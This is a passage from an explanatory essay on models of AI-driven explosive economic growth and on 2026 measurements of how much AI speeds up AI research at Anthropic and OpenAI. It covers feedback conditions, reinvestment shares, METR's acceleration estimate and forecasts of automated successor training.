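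Regulators could create weak links on purpose, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because governments that blocked it would give up enormous wealth and military power. They cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Britain repealed the bans by the 1840s.

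The British example concerns whether a technology eventually spreads, over decades, but much weaker restrictions can delay construction. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A year's delay would hardly change a forecast for the end of the century, but it would rule out tripling within a week.

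Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in either direction, because the models must be applied to economies quite unlike any economists have observed.

### Networks of research

Progress in one technology often speeds up research in another. Better chips run more AI researchers, who can improve both software and the next chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek treat the economy as a network of research sectors linked in this way and look for the condition under which growth in the whole network accelerates.

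To apply the condition to AI, Cunningham and colleagues first list everything that can accumulate, such as better algorithms, training computers and data. For each pair, they estimate how much faster one item would accumulate if there were 1% more of the other. These estimates form a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than 1.

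A network with two sectors, software and chip design, shows why the combination matters. Suppose AI does all the research in both, and the number of AI researchers equals software efficiency times chip efficiency. The eigenvalue condition then simplifies to

r(software) + r(chips) > 1

If chips and software each have a return of 0.6, neither can sustain acceleration alone. With λ at 0.6 and β at 1, each doubling of software efficiency cuts software's growth rate by 24% if chips don't improve. If chips and software improve together, each joint doubling raises their growth rate by 15%.

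This technological loop can accelerate even if AI does only part of the research. Suppose AI accounts for a constant fraction f of research effort in both sectors, in the sense that 1% more AI labour raises effort by f per cent. The condition becomes

f × [r(software) + r(chips)] > 1

Trammell and Korinek derive a return of about 5 for semiconductors from the history of Moore's Law, assuming that research outside the industry contributed nothing. Adding Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for software gives 6.2, so f has to exceed only about 16%. The threshold is low because chip research has been unusually productive. If other industries contributed to Moore's Law, or if chip research has become harder, f would have to be higher.

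Acceleration through chip design would also be slow at first, because the software loop could run many times before a new design reached a data centre.

The economic loop, in which AI's output pays for more computers, can in principle accelerate without better algorithms, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical economy of chips that make chips. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may also depend on the economy for data, because it may have to learn from what people and companies do at work. In that case, even a vast number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to grow to produce more data.

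### The condition with money included

Cunningham and colleagues combine the technological and economic loops in one condition. Growth in algorithmic efficiency accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1. Each term is made of elasticities, called "responses" below.

- **The research loop.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The term multiplies these two responses, then divides by 1 minus the response of new discoveries to the existing stock of algorithms. The division accounts for ideas getting harder to find.
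- **The loop through training and data.** More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training computers and more data. The term is the response of output to capability, multiplied by the sum of capability's responses to training compute and to data.
- **The loop through research computing.** Better algorithms raise capability and therefore output, which pays for computers that run experiments and AI researchers. The term multiplies the responses along this path and divides by the same quantity as the first.

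For example, suppose 1% better algorithms raise capability by 1%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. If the response of discovery to existing algorithms is 0.5, the first term is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

Suppose also that 1% more capability raises output by 0.2%. If capability's responses to training compute and data are 1 and 0.25, the second term is 0.2 × (1 + 0.25), or 0.25. If discovery's responses to the two kinds of research computing add up to 0.5, the third term is 0.2 × 0.5/0.5, or 0.2. The total is 1.05, so growth accelerates, although the research loop alone would have died out.

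The condition doesn't cover cases in which existing algorithms alone, or the loop through training and data alone, already sustain acceleration. It also holds only while the elasticities stay constant, and weak links would reduce them as growth continued.

Output can mean world output or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is obviously already happening, since a successful AI company can buy more chips without raising their price much. Evidence for the world version is thin. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

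How much a company's budget responds to capability depends partly on investors, who may pay for an improvement long before customers do. This strengthens the economic loop while investors are optimistic and weakens it when they lose confidence.

The economic terms also depend on what AI gets better at. If it improves only at designing algorithms, output barely responds, and the second and third terms fall towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate only on tasks with easily checked answers than across the board. Their numerical estimate covers only the research loop, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

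### Where the reinvestment share enters

The reinvestment share appears nowhere in the three terms. To see why, let K be the stock of machines and chips, and suppose output is a × K^ε. Here ε is the percentage rise in output that follows from 1% more capital, including any research the capital makes possible. Ignoring wear, the growth rate of K is

g = s × output / K = s × a × K^(ε−1)

If s = b × output^m, then g is proportional to K^(ε(1+m)−1)

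In the first line s is constant, and growth accelerates if ε is above 1. Doubling s doubles the growth rate at any given size but doesn't change ε. If ε is 0.9, growth slows as the economy gets larger, whether it reinvests 10% or 90%, and if ε is 1.1, growth accelerates in either case.

In the second line, the share changes by m% for each 1% rise in output, and growth accelerates if ε(1+m) is above 1. If ε is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the product is 1.08, so the rising share makes growth accelerate when it would otherwise slow. If ε is 1.1 and m is −0.2, the product is 0.88, so the falling share makes growth slow when it would otherwise accelerate.

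Cunningham and colleagues assume that computers and data accumulate in proportion to output, which means m is zero. If the reinvested share varied, both economic terms would be multiplied by 1 + m. In the example above, an m of −0.2 would reduce their sum from 0.45 to 0.36. The total would fall from 1.05 to 0.96, and growth would no longer accelerate.

Without outside money, the share can't rise above 100%, and once it reaches that limit, only ε matters. If m is 0.5, a share that starts at 10% reaches 100% after output has grown a hundredfold.

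It could fall for longer, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Trammell and Korinek show that this normally can't stop growth from accelerating when machines can replace all workers and keep improving. In the saving formula derived earlier, the share levels off at 1/θ as returns rise, so m goes to zero. The exception is a society, or an AI, whose dislike of uneven consumption grows without limit as it gets richer.

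Anthropic's accounts show that its computing bill was falling as a share of revenue. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold and its computing bill 3.8-fold, which corresponds to an m of about −0.5. If that trend continued, ε would have to exceed about 2 for growth to accelerate. It probably won't continue, because investors were covering much of the 2025 bill, but the example suggests that forecasters shouldn't assume a constant share.

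### Assumed shares and chosen shares

Some modellers choose the share invested in AI themselves. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is an early formal model of how fast AI might go from moderately useful to extremely capable. It assumes that investment in AI first surges and then settles at a fixed share.

During a surge like this, some of the growth comes from the rising share rather than from feedback. If spending on AI rose from 1% to 10% of output in five years, the rising share alone would make it grow by 58% a year. That growth would end once the share stopped rising. A forecaster who mistook the surge for feedback would expect growth to continue at a rate the loops couldn't sustain.

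Other modellers derive the investment share from people's preferences. In GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, investment is set at the level that best serves consumption over time. Trammell and Korinek describe the model as partly speculative and say it suggests that AI could do nearly all research and development within several years.

The saving formula shows why calculations of optimal investment can give enormous figures. At $15,000 per AI worker, Erdil and Besiroglu's economy has a payback time of about eight months. With impatience of 2% a year and θ at 2, the best share of output to reinvest is 49%. Growth is fastest if 70% of that pays for AI workers and the rest for ordinary capital, so about 35% of all output would go into AI. In a world economy of $100 trillion, that is $35 trillion a year, compared with Epoch AI's round figure of $1 trillion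 for the industry's capital spending in 2027. Even with θ at 4, the best investment in AI would be about $17 trillion a year.

The gap doesn't prove that companies are investing too little, because the calculation assumes that AI can already replace any worker for $15,000 and that investors know it. Real investors have to guess when such AI will arrive, and if they build too early, their chips lose much of their value while they wait. They also can't buy $35 trillion of chips, because the plants to make that many don't exist. A model that calculates the share to invest is therefore a better guide to what people would want to invest if AI could do everything than to what they will invest next year.

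### Growth measured in days

The eigenvalue condition and the three-part sum don't determine how long growth takes, so an economy that meets them may still need ten years to triple for the first time.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation allows a very high growth rate. For output to triple every week, an AI worker would have to cost about $83 to build if all output were reinvested, or about $8 with a saving share of 20%. These figures assume that ordinary capital, such as buildings and power stations, can multiply just as quickly.

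Erdil and Besiroglu say that delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly. That is reasonable for growth of about 30% a year, but their method doesn't extend to growth on a timescale of days. They treat working investment as an average of past spending in which recent spending counts most, so some of today's money becomes working capacity at once. With an average delay of one year, growth of 30% falls to about 24%, which is about the same as if every purchase took exactly a year.

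A factory that would triple every week without delays triples every 57 days with the averaged delay, compared with the 135 days calculated earlier for a fixed delay of a year. Growth is faster with the averaged delay because a little of each investment arrives immediately. To forecast growth over days, a modeller needs to know how much new capacity can start work within hours or weeks, and an average delay doesn't show this.

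Similarly, a simulation that advances a month at a time can't show a factory tripling within a week. Shortening the step to a day wouldn't help unless the modeller also included the time taken by training runs, deliveries and construction. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of the software loop is better suited to short periods than the whole-economy models, because the loop doesn't require new factories, but it too leaves out most of these delays.

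Very fast growth would also soon make one company's economics inseparable from the world's. A factory that earned 1% of world output and tripled its revenue every week would, in just over four weeks, be earning as much as the whole world economy does today. Either its customers' incomes would have to grow almost as fast, or it would have to stop relying on customers and use its output to build more of itself.

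## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

The economic models treat the strength of the research loop as an unknown. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from public data, leaving out the slower economic loops. They concluded that AI didn't yet help researchers enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, but that it was getting closer to that point.

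They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. One point is a small difference. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

### What one point has to add

Under their condition, progress accelerates if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the number of points that better algorithms add, and the research effort that each point adds.

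They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the second quantity they use 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' scores to the natural logarithm of their training compute. At that slope, tripling training compute adds about 7.1 points to a model's score, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

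They found almost no evidence on the third quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 15%.

Suppose a company triples its efficiency and gains 7.1 points. At the threshold, the better model also triples research effort. With a return of 1, the next tripling takes three times as much work as the last, so the company finds it in the same amount of time. The next tripling comes sooner if each point adds more than 15% to research effort, and later if it adds less.

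### From a fourfold uplift to 9%

To see how much a point has added in practice, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

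4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only 1.9-fold, so the next tripling takes about 60% longer than the last. To reach the threshold, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly 12-fold.

An average over 16 points may not show a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, noting that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

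### A threshold that moves

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. In the table, research effort still triples each year, but efficiency grows at different rates. Only the 15% threshold is Cunningham and colleagues' own result; the others come from putting different growth rates into their formula.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the rate covers | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
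|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13.5% |
| 6-fold | A value between the published estimates | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7.3% |

The threshold is almost the same as the 9% estimate at 6-fold growth, would equal it at about 7-fold, and is lower at 10-fold. Two published estimates of progress across all stages, 3.5-fold and 10-fold, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI research has already begun to accelerate by itself.

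Using the broadest estimate of efficiency growth, 10-fold a year, doesn't settle this. That estimate includes improvements after the initial training and comes from a later study than the 3-fold rate. The measure of research effort has to cover the same work and the same years, and effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year while research effort grew fivefold, the threshold would be about 11%, again above the estimate.

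The 6.5 is uncertain too, because it describes the effect of extra computing power and applies to better algorithms only if they help equally at every scale. The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the benefit of better algorithms varies with scale.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and "a first draft", and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

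### What the fourfold uplift measured

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then its newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could have without any AI. The question covered only projects respondents would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because other studies have found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

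The poll asked about Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was only 12 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same fourfold gain would work out to 12% per point.

An even larger adjustment goes the other way, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A fourfold rise in what people produce therefore raises total research effort by less than fourfold. If labour has a weight of one third, which matches one estimate of researchers' share of training costs, research effort rises only 1.6-fold. That is 2.9% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

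Technical workers elsewhere report less benefit. In a METR survey published in May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over 16 points, that would be a productivity gain of 2% to 4% per point before any adjustment for experiments. These are still people's own estimates, and respondents outside the leading companies may have had weaker models and different work.

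The gain can also be estimated without asking people how productive they feel. Based on 2023 figures, one extra point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running those workers, so if a company spends a tenth of its research budget on them, each point adds 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to exceed half of the budget at the upper value, and no share would be enough at the lower value.

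The 2023 figures are old and combine two studies of different tasks. But the calculation shows that the strength of the loop depends on how a company allocates its computing, because a better model helps research more when the company runs more copies of it on research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have started above 1%, so any uplift measured in January would have been a poor guide to the uplift in July.

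### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures automation more directly. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

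By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5, the level at which an AI would on its own identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

This percentage describes who does the work, so it doesn't directly measure speed. If the 26% no longer took people any time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because AI also saves time on tasks it doesn't lead. If AI progress currently amounts to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, tripling effective compute every week would require a speed-up of 25, which by the same reasoning means people could do only 4% of the original work.

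Anthropic assembled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. An AI judge that scored work too highly would overstate the index's level every month. It would also distort the trend if newer models described their own work more persuasively.

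Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Engineers also have to review the code, which became a new bottleneck as the amount grew.

An internal study from October gives more detail on where people slow the work down. By August, agents ran for six times as many hours as the employees directing them worked. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for someone to respond. If people had answered instantly, the agents could in principle have done five times as much in the same sessions. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of sessions in autumn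 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Faster replies would still leave people with more to read. In some of Anthropic's teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. The technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), points out that agent hours count time spent computing and using tools, which may not be useful work. Anthropic was also growing and reorganising as it adopted agents, and the study wasn't an experiment, so changes in output may have had other causes.

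### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up.

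In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one. OpenAI's ratio can't be compared directly with Anthropic's ratio of six, because it covers all of OpenAI's agents and research labour, whereas Anthropic's covers only interactive agents and the people directing them.

The rate of human intervention is a better measure of what the agents can do alone. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. It doesn't say how long the interventions took, so they may have been brief. But even a brief intervention can hold up the agent for hours if the person who has to notice and correct the problem is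 asleep.

Agents also did little of the high-level planning, which made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since January 2025, but it also had much more computing power by then, so agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase by less than these measures do.

### How well AI does research

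AI is strongest where a program can check the answer. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The 52-fold speed-up of the test code depends on how slow the code was at the start, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. A company that had already optimised its training code would gain much less. If efficiency now triples once a year, tripling it every week would also require a 52-fold speed-up, but the two numbers are unrelated.

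In another test, Anthropic found moments in research sessions when a person had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's in 64% of 129 cases. This sample favoured the AI because every case was one where the person's choice was known to have gone badly. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

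Anthropic also let agents run a whole AI safety project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

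Results are weaker on less tidy problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both choosing what to investigate and carrying it out. An AI factory would need both abilities, because one unexplained failure in a training run might hold up everything that depended on it.

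### How much faster Anthropic improved its models

The most useful evidence on speed is METR's study of Anthropic's models, because it measures how fast the models improved rather than how busy the agents were. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including its data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It then estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

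Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic nearly doubled the pace of its model development. The central estimate is a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and found that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

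If that 80% is right, AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic had reached a similar view two months earlier, in its August risk report. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls in October, with some saying the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Even the fourfold estimate from March is more than twice the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress. One would expect a gap of that size if labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one third, four times as much of it speeds up research 1.6-fold. The closeness of 1.6 to 1.7 may be a coincidence, since the figures come from different months and models.

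Outsiders can't check most of METR's work because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR said readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The index also uses tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the comparison also overstates how much progress sped up afterwards.

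A speed-up of 1.9 doesn't show that the research loop sustains its own acceleration. Anthropic's research could have jumped to a faster pace once and stayed there. Anthropic was also adding computing power throughout, whereas the condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that outside inputs stay fixed. Repeating the measurement every few months would show whether the pace was still rising, and comparing the pace with growth in staff and chips would help show why.

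### What forecasters expect

In a METR pilot study from August 2025, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) judged "a three-fold acceleration of effective compute scale-up by 2029" to be "plausible but unlikely". The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

A threefold acceleration is also the top of METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026. If scores on Anthropic's index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the two figures measure the same thing. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is well below threefold and covers only one company, but it makes the 8% look low.

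In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrased this as a 60%-plus chance of a model "fully training its successor", which is a stronger claim, since a company might have such a system without using it to train a successor. Neither version includes a speed. A system that took three months to train each successor would fulfil the forecast but produce only four generations a year.

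The fastest of these forecasts depends on full automation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a possible future in which AI compresses years of progress "into months or less". Their coauthors include Clark and other AI company employees, academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Davidson and Eth, whose estimates the paper builds on. The paper cites some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The authors agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

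Chan and colleagues use returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for the period after full automation. If returns stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The table converts these speeds into tripling times. It treats a year of progress at today's pace as a tenfold rise in effective compute, as Davidson and Houlden do.

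| Estimate or forecast | Speed-up | Tripling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 1 | 174 days |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic, October 2026 | 1.9 (1.3 to 3) | 92 days (58 to 134) |
| Threefold acceleration in METR's 2025 pilot | 3 | 58 days |
| Chan and colleagues, about 1.5 years after full automation | 10 | 17 days |
| Tripling every week | 25 | 7 days |

METR's estimate would have to increase about 13-fold to reach weekly tripling, and the acceleration that forecasters thought unlikely by 2029 would have to increase eightfold. Chan and colleagues' calculation comes much closer. In the simplest model with a constant return to research, the speed-up would rise from tenfold to 25-fold in only about five more weeks, because the growth rate would be rising fast.

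Those five weeks are less than half as long as a three-month training run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow steps like these would limit progress.
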